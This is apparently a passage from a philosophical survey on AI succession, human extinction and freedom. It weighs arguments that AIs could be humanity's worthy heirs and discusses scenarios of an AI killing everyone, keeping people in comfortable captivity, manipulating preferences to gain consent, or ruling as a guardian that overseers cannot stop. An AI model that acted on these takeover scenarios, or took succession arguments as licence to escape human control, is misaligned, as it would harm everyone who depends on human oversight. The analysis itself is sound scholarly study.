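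This has the same structure as MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, in which one low factor makes the whole product low. Yudkowsky would welcome a future full of minds very unlike ours if they had varied and interesting lives, but he thinks such minds are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and that developers won't produce them by accident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Training may likewise leave AIs with tastes that only loosely match what their developers rewarded.

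The AI researcher Katja Grace questions how fragile value is in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that a human face is also complicated and would look terrible without a nose, yet AI systems learn to draw faces with noses. Perhaps they can learn human values equally well. The comparison is evidence that an AI could *represent* our values, since it would draw on the vast human record, but it is weaker evidence that the AI would adopt them as its own. Even so, Yudkowsky's conclusion that almost all value would be lost needs more support than the boredom example, because a future without boredom may be much worse than it could have been and still much better than empty space.

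Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes a position between these in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He suggests that an AI with preferences unlike ours might flourish on its own terms, and that we might be glad for it. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future has to be worth more than 90.

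Christiano guessed that flourishing AIs would on average recover about 25% of the value lost by building unaligned AI, but said that further thought might lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90%. He thinks many people are too optimistic because they compare AIs to children. One could equally compare them to corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He does not claim this comparison is accurate either, but the two comparisons show how little anyone can infer about AI successors from the fact that humans made them.

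The economist Robin Hanson extends the comparison with children in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He points out that AIs will descend from our culture, and that our biological descendants will also differ greatly from us. A medieval monk might find much of modern life empty or wicked. If we don't call it a catastrophe that our values replaced his, we need a reason to call it one when AIs' values replace ours. One reply is that modern people still share the monk's capacity for love, grief and boredom, which an AI might lack, though this reply would fail if the AIs shared those capacities. Another is that later generations usually changed their minds through argument and experience, whereas the AIs in this scenario killed everyone who disagreed.

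**Species membership.** Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. The charge has some force, because if an AI can suffer, being made of silicon is no reason to ignore its pain. But equal concern for pain doesn't imply that people must be indifferent to the survival of their own kind, just as a father can believe that his neighbour's children matter as much as his own without accepting them as replacements.

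Bernard Williams defended this sort of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thinks a human who sided with them would have misunderstood what ethics is for. Handfield, in *A good exit*, agrees that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, based on the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks the impartial reasons will probably come to favour ending it, which could leave our descendants with a tragic conflict. Partiality explains why humans may resist replacement, but an observer with no ties to us could accept everything Williams says and still judge the successors' future better.

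### The recent debate over succession

Several people in and around the AI industry now openly defend handing over to AI. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued for this view in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that humanity has no single view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AIs or to augmented humans is inevitable, and he encouraged people to regard the AIs as offspring whose achievements they can be proud of.

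These steps support only an incomplete prediction, since intelligent people often fail to gain power over less intelligent ones, and they do not justify the pride. Everyone's death is also inevitable, but that does not make it acceptable to kill people. Sutton does say that we can try to give the successors good values, as parents do with their children, which would be unnecessary if any successor were good enough.

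The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is more selective, calling for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. Faggella thinks a successor should at least be conscious and able to keep developing new capacities, and he worries that the current race between AI companies will produce one with neither quality. Unlike Sutton's position, his therefore gives him a reason to slow down, though it still leaves whoever builds the system to judge whether it is worthy.

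Kulveit, who criticised Bostrom's comparison with surgery, asks in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) why the idea that AIs are our worthy heirs spreads. People who build AI may believe both that they are good people and that their work could end humanity. The idea relieves this tension, so it will appeal to them whether or not it is true. This is a reason to check the argument carefully when AI developers make it, though it does not show which premise is false. Opponents have comforting beliefs of their own, such as that nothing could ever matter as much as humans do.

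### The people killed to make way

Assuming for the sake of argument that all four premises are true, we can compare two histories. In the first, everyone freely chooses to have no more children, lives a full life and leaves the world to conscious AIs, which lead good lives. In the second, the AIs' creators release a system that kills all eight billion people, and then the same AIs lead the same lives. The futures are identical, so any objection to the second history must be about the killing.

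On the total view, the happiness of enough successors can outweigh the deaths of all humans. Bostrom's estimate of the potential lives lost to delay implies that if killing everyone let the AIs start settling the supercluster even one second earlier, more than ten billion billion lives would be gained for each person killed. An AI could also pass Christiano's test after murdering everyone, because he mostly sets aside what happens to people on Earth and asks what the successors do with the rest of the universe.

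Defenders of the total view can correctly say that it ranks outcomes and does not license every way of reaching them. But in saying so they concede that the successors' welfare is not all that matters morally. Each victim had a claim not to be killed, and the happiness of beings who did not yet exist gives nobody the right to override that claim. McMahan's idea of the respect owed to persons and Finneron-Burns's contractualism both support this, since no benefit to a later AI can justify a killing to the person who is killed.

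AI successors would not inherit the guilt for humanity's destruction. Suppose that settlers exterminate the people of an island, and that their great-grandchildren live happily there without harming anyone. The great-grandchildren's lives are worth living, and it would be wrong to kill them, but the extermination is no less a crime. Similarly, the AIs' good lives would not be worthless because of how their world began. The island's new inhabitants could at least compensate surviving relatives of the dead, whereas if AIs replaced humanity, no humans would be left to compensate.

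The first history avoids this wrong only if people really choose it. An AI that persuaded everyone with false promises, or made children unaffordable, would not have their consent. People who refused a handover could reasonably ask to keep living and having children alongside the AIs, and a successor with any claim to moral worth would have to justify refusing them.

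## Loss of freedom: options, self-government and domination

In comfortable captivity, people live long and happy lives, and the human species and its culture may survive. Many people would still object that the captives are not free. They could mean that the captives have too few options, that they do not govern themselves, or that they live at the mercy of a master. These complaints usually go together, but a standard example in political philosophy separates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone, although the law allows him to whip them whenever he likes.

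### The slave with a kind master

Philosophers who understand freedom as options ask what a person can do. Like Matthew Kramer, Schmidt (2023) holds in *The freedom of future people* that a person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. Others think she is free to do it as long as no other person stops her. Someone too ill to leave the house is unfree to go out on Schmidt's view but free on the other, while someone locked in by a guard is unfree on both.

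Her overall freedom depends on all her options together. Counting them requires a rule for what counts as one option, because two wine cellars give her more freedom than two bottles of wine. Most philosophers also give good options more weight than poor ones. On this understanding, the kind master's slaves have a fair amount of freedom, and more than a cruel master's slaves. A slave also becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and avoid trouble. Many people find these conclusions hard to accept.

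Freedom as self-government is control over one's own life or, for a group, over its common affairs. A gambler who wants to stop but keeps betting has the option of stopping, since nobody forces him to bet, but he does not govern himself. The slave might have excellent self-control and still have no say in the laws that make him another man's property. A whole people can be in the same position. The encyclopedia gives the example of an empire that has absolute power over a colony but hardly uses it. When the colony wins independence, its new government interferes in people's lives more than the empire ever did. The people then have fewer options but govern themselves, and most of us would say they have become freer.

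Isaiah Berlin distrusted the idea of freedom as self-mastery because rulers can claim to serve what people would really want. He accepted that someone might force him to do something for his own good, but he denied that he would still be free just because his wiser self had supposedly agreed. An AI could defend keeping people in comfortable captivity by claiming that their wiser selves agreed to it.

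Republicans, in the sense of a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, think the slave is unfree because he has a master, however that master behaves. Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, gives three conditions for one person to dominate another:

1. He has the capacity to interfere with her.
2. He can do so with impunity and at will.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that she is in a position to make.

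The kind master meets all of these conditions. He can forbid a slave to visit a friend, nobody will punish him for it, and the slave could otherwise have gone. Interference here means a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choices worse. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) gives the example of someone who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat on the train, which upsets the stranger's plans but does her no injustice. Pettit compares options to doors, and says freedom requires both that the doors are open and that there is "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little difficulty or penalty.

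The table compares these examples with a community whose rules regulate the smallest details of life, but whose members all know the rules and can rely on them.

| Situation | Options | Self-government | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaves with a kind master | Many, while he stays kind | No | No |
| Neglected colony | Many | No | No |
| Independent country with an active government | Fewer | Yes | Yes, if citizens control the government |
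| Community with strict, fixed rules | Very few | Only if the members make the rules | Yes, if fixed rules are enough |

Hardly anyone would want to live in the last community, so non-domination can't be the only kind of freedom worth having.

Kramer and Ian Carter deny that we need a separate concept to explain why the slave is unfree, because they count combinations of options. Suppose a slave could insult his master today and visit the town tomorrow. A free man can do both, either or neither, which gives him four combinations. If the master would lock the slave up for an insult, the slave cannot do both, so he is less free even if he never insults anyone. If the master would tolerate any insult, all four combinations remain, and if there is a 1% chance that he wouldn't, the slave loses very little freedom. Republicans reply that the slave still has a master, whose power needs to be reduced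 however good his character is. An AI ruler that is almost certain to behave well therefore takes away little freedom on Carter and Kramer's view, but it may still dominate everyone on the republican view.

### When is power arbitrary?

Republicans call the master's power arbitrary because the slave has no control over it, even if he can predict his master's behaviour perfectly. Discretion is not always arbitrary. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has wide discretion, but it has to answer for how it pursues the goals Congress set.

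On a procedural definition, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. On a democratic definition, the people subject to the power have to control it themselves. In Pettit's example of such control, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. When he refuses her a drink, he interferes with her, but on her own instructions.

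If an AI ruled through a published code that it could not break, and that neither it nor any human could change, its power would be arbitrary by the democratic definition but not by the procedural one. The democratic definition seems better here, since a people that can never change its laws is hardly free, even if those laws are predictable. If the AI could rewrite the code at will, its power would be arbitrary by both definitions.

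Neither definition mentions whether the power is just or good for people, and this is deliberate. If "arbitrary" meant "unjust", we would need a complete theory of justice before we could call anyone unfree, and the claim that unjust power takes away freedom would only restate the definition.

### Would freedom matter if a machine chose better?

Freedom is useful partly because people make mistakes. Schmidt points out that our tastes change more than we expect, so we need options for wants we don't yet have. It also makes sense to try several careers before committing to one, and people who live in different ways can learn from each other's failures. For reasons like these, Carter thinks freedom has "non-specific" value, beyond the value of being free to do particular things. Money is similar, because we want it for purposes we can't yet foresee as well as for particular purchases.

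This reason weakens if an AI chooses better than we do. If it could predict that a man would hate law and love carpentry, he wouldn't have to waste three years at law school finding out. He would still need some way to check its predictions and to dismiss it if they got worse, unless we stipulate that the AI never errs, in which case there would be no mistakes to correct.

Freedom can also be part of a good life. Schmidt cites Thomas Hurka's argument that agency requires people to reject options, so they must have options to reject. If an AI assigns a woman to carpentry, she may be happy, but she hasn't exercised the agency of a woman who chose it over law. Even an AI that chose better than she would couldn't give her that agency by choosing for her, though it might provide enough health and comfort to make up for the loss. Psychologists also find that people without choices come to feel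 helpless. An AI might prevent that feeling with drugs, or with choices that make no difference, but neither would restore people's agency.

People who value freedom for its own sake can say that it keeps this value however well a machine chooses for them. It is hard to know how much weight this value deserves. Another brand of toothpaste adds an option, but few people would give up anything for it. Schmidt's own case for freedom doesn't depend on freedom being valuable for its own sake.

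Of the reasons to value freedom, equal status is the one least affected by a machine's better judgement. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes republican freedom as being able to look others "squarely in the eye", without fear or deference. A chess grandmaster has no right to move a beginner's pieces for her, even though the beginner would win more games that way, because the beginner's right to play does not depend on how well she plays.

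Critics of republicanism reply that parents have great power over their children, and few people want to abolish it. If a superintelligence surpassed adults as far as adults surpass toddlers, perhaps treating adults as its wards would not insult them. But parental authority ends when the child grows up, and courts can take children away from parents who abuse it. Neither limit would apply to an AI that ruled permanently and answered to no one.

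### The freedom of people not yet born

If freedom is valuable for these reasons, it should be just as valuable to people born in a thousand years. Schmidt therefore defends "long-term liberalism", the view that institutions should make freedom a central goal and often pay particular attention to the freedom of people in the far future. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly when it rejected a government climate plan for postponing too much of the cut in emissions and so failing to protect freedom over time.

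Some reasons to value freedom become stronger over long periods. An experiment in living benefits more people if more generations can learn from it. If ways of life keep changing as fast as they have over the past two centuries, our descendants will want things we can't foresee. Schmidt thinks they might be much freer than we are, for instance if automation frees them from work they dislike. He also warns that an authoritarian leader might use AI to lock in a much less free society.

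How strongly the loss of freedom counts against extinction depends on whether we should promote freedom or respect it. Promoting freedom means bringing about more of it. Schmidt assumes that an increase in freedom counts for more when it goes to someone who has little, and that creating very free people also makes the world better. He cites one estimate of 100 trillion future people, so on these assumptions extinction would be an enormous loss of freedom.

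Respecting freedom means leaving people enough of it and not taking it away without justification. Schmidt assumes that we owe this respect to particular persons or kinds of person. It gives us a reason not to create people who will have hardly any freedom, but no reason to create free people. He concludes that respect gives us only a weak reason to prevent extinction, which is that people might lose much of their freedom beforehand. Respect counts much more clearly against a permanent dictatorship, because the people living under it would exist and have too little freedom.

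Schmidt also argues that the risk of extinction already makes living people less free. He draws on Maria Paola Ferretti, who thinks that a person's freedom depends on how likely she is to be able to use her options. If a man plans to play Russian roulette with his partner while she sleeps, she has less freedom even if she survives and never finds out. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040, nobody can be more than 90% likely to carry out a plan for 2041. Schmidt's other argument starts from Scheffler's claim that many of our projects lose their value if nobody comes after us. If better options make us freer, anything that threatens humanity's survival makes us less free by making our options worse.

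### After extinction, nobody is unfree

These last two arguments concern people who are already alive. After a sudden extinction, nobody has a master or lives under laws they had no say in. Bruce Tonn, whom Schmidt quotes, calls premature extinction the worst case for preserving options, because there would be "no options at all for future generations". But those generations would not exist, so nobody would be left without options.

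A freedom-based account can easily explain why the killing is bad, because it takes away every option that eight billion people had. Explaining what else would be lost is harder. Schmidt's explanation depends on his assumption that we have reason to create free people as well as to make existing people free. This means adding up freedom across everyone who ever lives, as the total view does with well-being, and leads to similar problems.

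Suppose one future has 10 billion people, each with a freedom of 100, and another has 200 billion people, each with a freedom of 1. The first has more freedom in total, one trillion against 200 billion. Schmidt, however, gives extra weight to people with little freedom. He doesn't fix a formula, but suppose we take the square root of each person's freedom before adding. Each person then counts for 10 in the first future and 1 in the second, so the totals are 100 billion and 200 billion. The second future now ranks higher because of a weighting meant to help the least free, even though everyone in it is barely free.

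Schmidt also notes that most measures of freedom have no negative values, so a slave with a few options would add a little to the total, and an enormous population of slaves could outweigh a small free one. He suggests fixing this with something like the critical-level theories described earlier, but with a range instead of a single level, so that extra people whose freedom falls within the range make the world neither better nor worse. Adding slaves would then no longer count as an improvement, but the idea of freedom alone gives little guidance on where to set the range.

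Collective self-government offers another explanation of why extinction is bad. If humanity is something like a corporation that outlives its members, killing everyone destroys an existing self-governing body. This would also explain why extinction seems different if everyone freely decides to have no more children, since a body that votes to dissolve itself is still governing itself. But humanity has never governed itself as one body. A defender of the freedom view would probably do better to admit that the rest of extinction's badness comes from lost lives or lost value, and use freedom to explain what is bad about catastrophes that people survive.

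### What disempowerment takes away

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power over people from the power to do things. Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has this power over players who agree to his training plan, but they aren't disempowered. Bales uses *domination* for illegitimate power over people, *incapacitation* for people's loss of the power to build good lives, with food, shelter and friends, and *disenfranchisement* for humans' loss of influence over how civilization develops. These correspond to losses of non-domination, options and collective self-government respectively. The match for domination is inexact because Pettit doesn't define it by whether the power is legitimate.

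An AI could gain the power to do things without anyone losing that power. If a researcher cures cancer, she can do more because she is richer, and her patients can do more because they are healthier. Power over people is different, because someone is always subject to it. As Bales points out, the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power is about the power to do things, so a further argument is needed to show why people would lose their own power.

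An AI might rule people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Bales argues that this requires abilities within a certain range, because a system that was too weak could not rule, while a strong enough one would not need human workers and would have little to fear from them. Even within that range, an AI might do better by trading with people than by coercing them.

An AI could also take resources that people need. This is more likely if its goal has no limit, such as making as much money as possible forever, than if it only has to advise on a single trade within the next minute. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment would be relatively strong if AIs had unlimited goals and far greater abilities than ours, but he thinks the arguments that they will have these are speculative. His paper sets aside cases in which people use AI to seize power, or in which the world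 gradually becomes too complex for humans to steer.

These arguments are about power that AI systems would use, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to AIs having such power at all, even if they are friendly. AIs that controlled armies and economies could overrule people even if they never did.

Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no wills. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination by removing the influence of officials' moods and biases, provided it does not simply impose the will of whoever built it. This is plausible for a program that processes loan applications, but much less so for the AI in comfortable captivity, which has its own aims and rules people to pursue them.

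People could also lose influence over civilization but keep everything else. Bales imagines that humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way, perhaps leaving us alone because we have weapons that could hurt them. This probably wouldn't make us unfree. People on Earth could still run their own affairs, just as Norwegians govern themselves even though they can't vote in Brazil. Losing the rest of the galaxy might be a huge loss of value, but it seems to be a loss of freedom only if humanity had some claim to it.

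### Dystopias with and without a ruler

Ord's category of unrecoverable dystopia covers more than tyranny. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he divides these worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants the system, and in a *desired* dystopia, most people do.

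Scott Alexander gives an example of the undesired kind. Everyone has to spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, including this one. They all hate the system, but each obeys for fear of the others. They have no master whose mood they need to watch. Their lives may even be free of arbitrary power on the procedural definition, since everybody knows the rules and the rules always apply. But they lose a third of every day to a system they can't control. Their lack of self-government explains what is wrong here better than domination does.

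A desired dystopia is harder for a freedom-based account to criticise. Suppose everyone votes to let an AI rule forever in exchange for comfort. The voters govern themselves in making this choice, but their grandchildren have no vote and can't dismiss the ruler. If each generation could reverse the decision, the grandchildren would be as free as the voters were. The account therefore objects to the arrangement's permanence, even if every voter was sincere. Bales also mentions that AI systems could shape people's beliefs and preferences. If the AI had trained the voters to want its rule, their approval would be poor evidence that they governed themselves.

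### Extinction, captivity and dictatorship

The table applies the three concepts of freedom to the cases in which people lose the most.

| Case | Options | Self-government | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | The victims lose all of them | Ends | Nobody has a master, because nobody is left |
| Comfortable captivity | Perhaps many, but none that threaten the AI's rule | People may run their private lives but not their common affairs | Everyone loses it |
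| AI-backed dictatorship | As many as the rulers allow | Only the rulers keep it | Everyone except the rulers loses it |

If an AI keeps people in comfortable captivity but cures diseases and does all the work, the captives could have more options than most people have today. Someone who values only options can then object only to the few that are missing, such as replacing the government or building a rival AI. These missing options may matter more than thousands of choices about food and entertainment, and a measure that weights options by their quality could reflect this.

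If we count only how many people have a master, the dictatorship is slightly better than captivity, because the rulers are free. But most people would probably resent human masters more. Human rulers treat their equals as inferiors, which gives anyone who values freedom for the sake of equal status an extra reason to object. An AI with aims of its own may not regard itself as superior to its captives.

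Domination can't be all that matters. If it were, sudden extinction would be better than either case, since it leaves nobody with a master. Enslaved people have usually tried to stay alive, often hoping that they or their children would one day be free, and they did not accept slavery by doing so. The captives have no such hope, but killing them would still take away their remaining choices, including whether a life without that hope is worth living.

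## The argument that a benevolent superintelligence would still dominate us

In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that computers might take control and that, if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that being looked after like a family pet was just what people would want. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even a friendly superintelligence, one that cares about people's interests, would leave them unfree, just as a pet is still owned when its owner is kind. He considers this a strong reason to stop research that might produce one.

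Sparrow's argument matters because it concerns the outcome many AI developers hope for. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares building superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would refuse to board whatever the odds.

### The argument and Sparrow's replies

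The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. We should want to be free.
2. We are free only if nothing dominates us.
3. An agent dominates us if it can interfere in our choices at will and we can't control it, even if it never interferes.
4. A friendly superintelligence would be such an agent.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Premises 2 and 3 come from Pettit's account of domination. Sparrow supports premise 4 by claiming that humans could not restrain a system that far outsmarted them. People who worry about superintelligence usually accept this claim, and they want to make such a system friendly because only its own goals would stop it from harming anyone.

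Sparrow argues that a superintelligence that interfered with people only for their own good would still dominate them, just as a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. Suppose the system stops a man from spending his savings on a boat because it correctly predicts that he would regret it. The man benefits, but he couldn't have refused the help. In Sparrow's view, power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

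The system might instead ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow agrees that people can use AI as a tool in this way, but he says consultation isn't enough, because power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must justify its actions in terms its citizens accept, and something must stop it if they aren't convinced. As a last resort, they can overthrow it. People could argue with a superintelligence, but they couldn't stop it if it went ahead anyway.

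Sparrow admits that a system that would never want to harm anyone stretches republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He still thinks people would be unfree, because the system could destroy them if it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, he says, the AI would have to be unable to act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that this is achievable, because engineers may be unable to impose such a limit on a superintelligence and the AI's fixed idea of our interests might be wrong. He also wonders whether a system that can't form certain desires is a genuine agent. Luck replies that most of us could never want to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.

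Sparrow concedes too much here by his own standard. Suppose an AI that can only want what is good for people forbids a woman to climb a dangerous mountain. It hasn't acted against her interests and never could, but she can't overrule it. If power is compatible with freedom only when people can resist it, limiting what the AI can want isn't enough. People would also have to set those limits themselves and be able to change them.

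Sparrow also uses Pettit's *eyeball test* of whether people can look each other in the eye. He thinks humanity might try to please a superintelligence in case it turned against them, much as cats and dogs try to please the people who feed them. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that people fail the test if someone else's power to interfere gives them good reason for fear or deference, whether or not they feel afraid. A timid citizen is therefore free even if she fears a neighbour who has no power over her, and a slave is unfree even if he is brave enough to defy his master.

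This makes the benevolent guardian a harder case than Sparrow suggests. If people know that the guardian overrules them only for good reasons, they have little reason to fear it and nothing to gain by flattering it. They would still have reason to give way in any dispute, because they would lose. Sparrow's picture of anxious pets fits an AI whose goodwill people can't be sure of.

### The comparison with God

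Luck tests the argument by putting God in place of the superintelligence. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. On Sparrow's reasoning, such a God would dominate us even without ever intervening in the world, because God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore want there to be no God, however good. Many people would find that hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but wish that God existed.

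Sparrow could accept the conclusion. He could also point out that people would have to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody chose to give God power. Someone can be content under a kind king whose family has always ruled and still think it wrong to crown one in a republic. And God is good by definition, while an AI's goodness depends on whether its developers succeed. These differences affect who is responsible and how big the risk is, but they don't show that people would be freer under God than under an equally good machine. Sparrow therefore has to say either that a perfectly good God would be unwelcome or that some domination might be worth having.

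Luck also quotes a 1997 passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a state without domination. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's, though he grants that it may only be a figure of speech. Either way, the passage gives the guardian little support, because an incorruptible official in a republic would still work under laws that the citizens could change.

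### Should we want to be completely free?

Luck himself would rather revise premise 1. He describes two futures in which humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, grows rich with its help and becomes decadent. To protect their luxuries, people decide to attack every alien civilization that has superintelligence or is close to having it. In the first future, the AI can't act against humanity's interests, and people go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

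He concludes that we should want *optimal freedom*, meaning as much freedom as we can have while something can still overrule us for the right reasons. An agent that aimed at this would allow small wrongs. For example, it would not step in when a parent scolded a child slightly too harshly, because the parent's freedom to raise the child matters more, but it would stop the parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

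Republicans accept that it can be right to stop people. On Pettit's account, a liberty matters only if everyone can exercise it at the same time. A liberty to conquer others fails this condition, since the victims would lose their own liberties. Stopping the attack therefore takes away nothing republicans want to protect. They could even prefer that future on republican grounds, because the aliens escape domination.

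The AI in that future dominates humanity because it could also close a newspaper or cancel an election. Luck's example gives us a reason to want such a powerful AI only if nothing weaker could prevent the atrocity. People might instead restrain themselves through courts and treaties, or through an AI whose powers they had limited. Luck could answer that such institutions sometimes fail, and that anything strong enough to stop all of humanity could do much else too. The disagreement is then about how much protection people would give up by relying on institutions they can control.

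Luck's comparison with parents raises the same issue. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some power over their children that the children can't control, because without it children would lose adequate care and intimacy with their parents. Luck uses the comparison to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children. But Gheaus also thinks that parents should dominate their children as little as possible. By that standard, a guardian that could overrule anyone about anything would be acceptable only if more limited arrangements would protect people much less well.

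It is also unclear who would decide how much freedom is optimal. In Luck's proposal, the AI judges when its own interference is right, so people who disagree with it about where harsh scolding ends and cruelty begins have to accept its view. Its reasons may always be good, but people who can never settle such questions themselves have lost self-government. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence is the right kind of agent to hold this power.

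### Does unlikely interference make people unfree?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject premise 3, since they measure lost freedom by how likely interference is. On their view, the guardian's subjects lose less freedom, but they still lose every option that it would in fact close, even if it has a good reason. If it would stop a man from buying a boat, he isn't free to buy one. But the guardian also prevents murder, theft and war, which take away far more options, so on this view most people would probably be freer under the guardian than they are now.

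The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a related complaint, that republicans object to the mere possibility that someone might treat us badly. Pettit answers that what an agent is able to do differs from what might happen. Suppose an employer can fire a woman for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time. He already has power over her, while a stranger would gain the same power only if he bought the company. She should worry about the stranger only as far as he is likely to buy it. But she can also object that her employer has this power now, however unlikely he is to fire her.

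An AI guardian that nobody can control is only a possibility at present, so people should weigh the danger by its probability. Once one existed, they would live under its power. On Pettit's account, people can be under another's power without realising it, so this would be true even if the guardian hid so well that nobody knew it existed.

Republicans can answer the charge that they worry about imaginary events by pointing out that power is a fact about the actual world. But this doesn't show that power makes anyone less free when there is no chance that the agent will misuse it. The employer might lose his temper or take up new political views, whereas the guardian, by stipulation, will never act badly. Still, every law and every private plan stands only because the guardian allows it. Republicans think this alone makes people unfree, while Carter and Kramer do not, and neither side has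 an argument that should convince the other.

Kolodny thinks the main complaint against having a master is *subordination*, which means ranking as another person's inferior. Pettit illustrates how this differs from domination with Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted his power, she would no longer be his subordinate, but he would still dominate her until the law changed.

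On Kolodny's account, people can be subordinate only to other human beings, so the guardian couldn't subordinate anyone. Even if we extended the idea to machines, a guardian that took no pride in its power might not count as subordinating us. Kolodny and Pettit both condemn slavery, but their explanations of why it is wrong imply different verdicts on the guardian. The guardian example also weakens the appeal to equal status as a reason to value freedom, if that appeal is only about who looks down on whom. Someone who still objects to the guardian after learning that it looks down on nobody is probably objecting to its power.

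### Could any society avoid domination?

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that nobody could be free in the republican sense. To escape domination by their government, the people must have the power to resist it. But a people with that power could also dominate any individual. Each citizen therefore lives under the power of either the government or the other citizens.

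If Simpson is right, Sparrow's argument is much weaker, because people who refused to build the guardian would still have their fellow citizens as potential masters. They would only be choosing between masters, and a guardian that always behaved well might be the best available.

Pettit replies that people who might band together are not yet an agent that can act. Suppose a man walks into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate him if each knows the others would back them up in telling him to leave. If they don't know about each other's hostility, they don't yet dominate him, though they might come to.

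An organised people may also be unable to do whatever it likes. Pettit distinguishes groups that can make new plans from groups that can only carry out plans they already have. A town council can work out a response to almost any problem. Drivers can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Pettit thinks citizens under a constitution resemble the drivers. They have procedures for electing representatives and challenging officials in court, but none for persecuting a particular person.

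Kolodny objects that the people could persecute someone simply by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit answers that people who can follow a plan together can't necessarily abandon it together. This is only partly reassuring, since majorities have often found ways to persecute minorities. Pettit accepts that a people might gain this power, but says this should concern us only as far as it is probable. He therefore judges unorganised crowds by probability and organised agents by their power. Carter and Kramer could ask why probability isn't enough in both cases.

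Even so, the reply helps Sparrow's argument, because a superintelligence can make new plans and doesn't have to wait for anyone to join it. The guardian could act against a woman immediately, while her neighbours could do so only after joining together.

Pettit also argues that a government's power is acceptable only if citizens share control of it equally enough that those who lose have good reason to see the result as tough luck. His example is a public decision to build a prison in someone's backyard. The neighbours may hate it, but they can accept that a fair system would have reached the same decision even if no official wished them harm. The guardian bears no ill will either, so its subjects would also have reason to think that a decision against them wasn't hostile, but they would have had no share in making it.

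### Designs that people could control

Premise 4 describes a superintelligence that people can't control, so a different design might escape the argument. Pettit says a state dominates its citizens if it can keep them from leaving, single out individuals as it likes, or impose whatever general laws it wants. Fixed rules could prevent an AI from doing the first two by guaranteeing a right to leave and requiring it to treat similar cases alike. But if the AI could choose the rules, everyone would still be subject to its will.

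Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a more limited AI that tries to do what its mandate requires. It has authority over one area, such as monitoring existential risks, and that authority lapses unless people periodically renew it. Human institutions have the legal right to suspend or dissolve the AI. Rost thinks it would still dominate people, because a legal right to override it doesn't prevent domination if nobody can use that right in practice. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate because they can judge whether the bank is doing its job. They might not know when to intervene with a superintelligence, and it might be able to stop them if they tried.

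The usual remedy for a dominating institution is reform, but Rost argues that this doesn't work when the domination comes from the gap in ability. Safeguards that normally work independently would also fail together. A secretive central bank can still be accountable to legislators who can replace its governors. With a superintelligence, people might be unable to understand it, question it effectively or punish it, all because they couldn't assess what it was doing.

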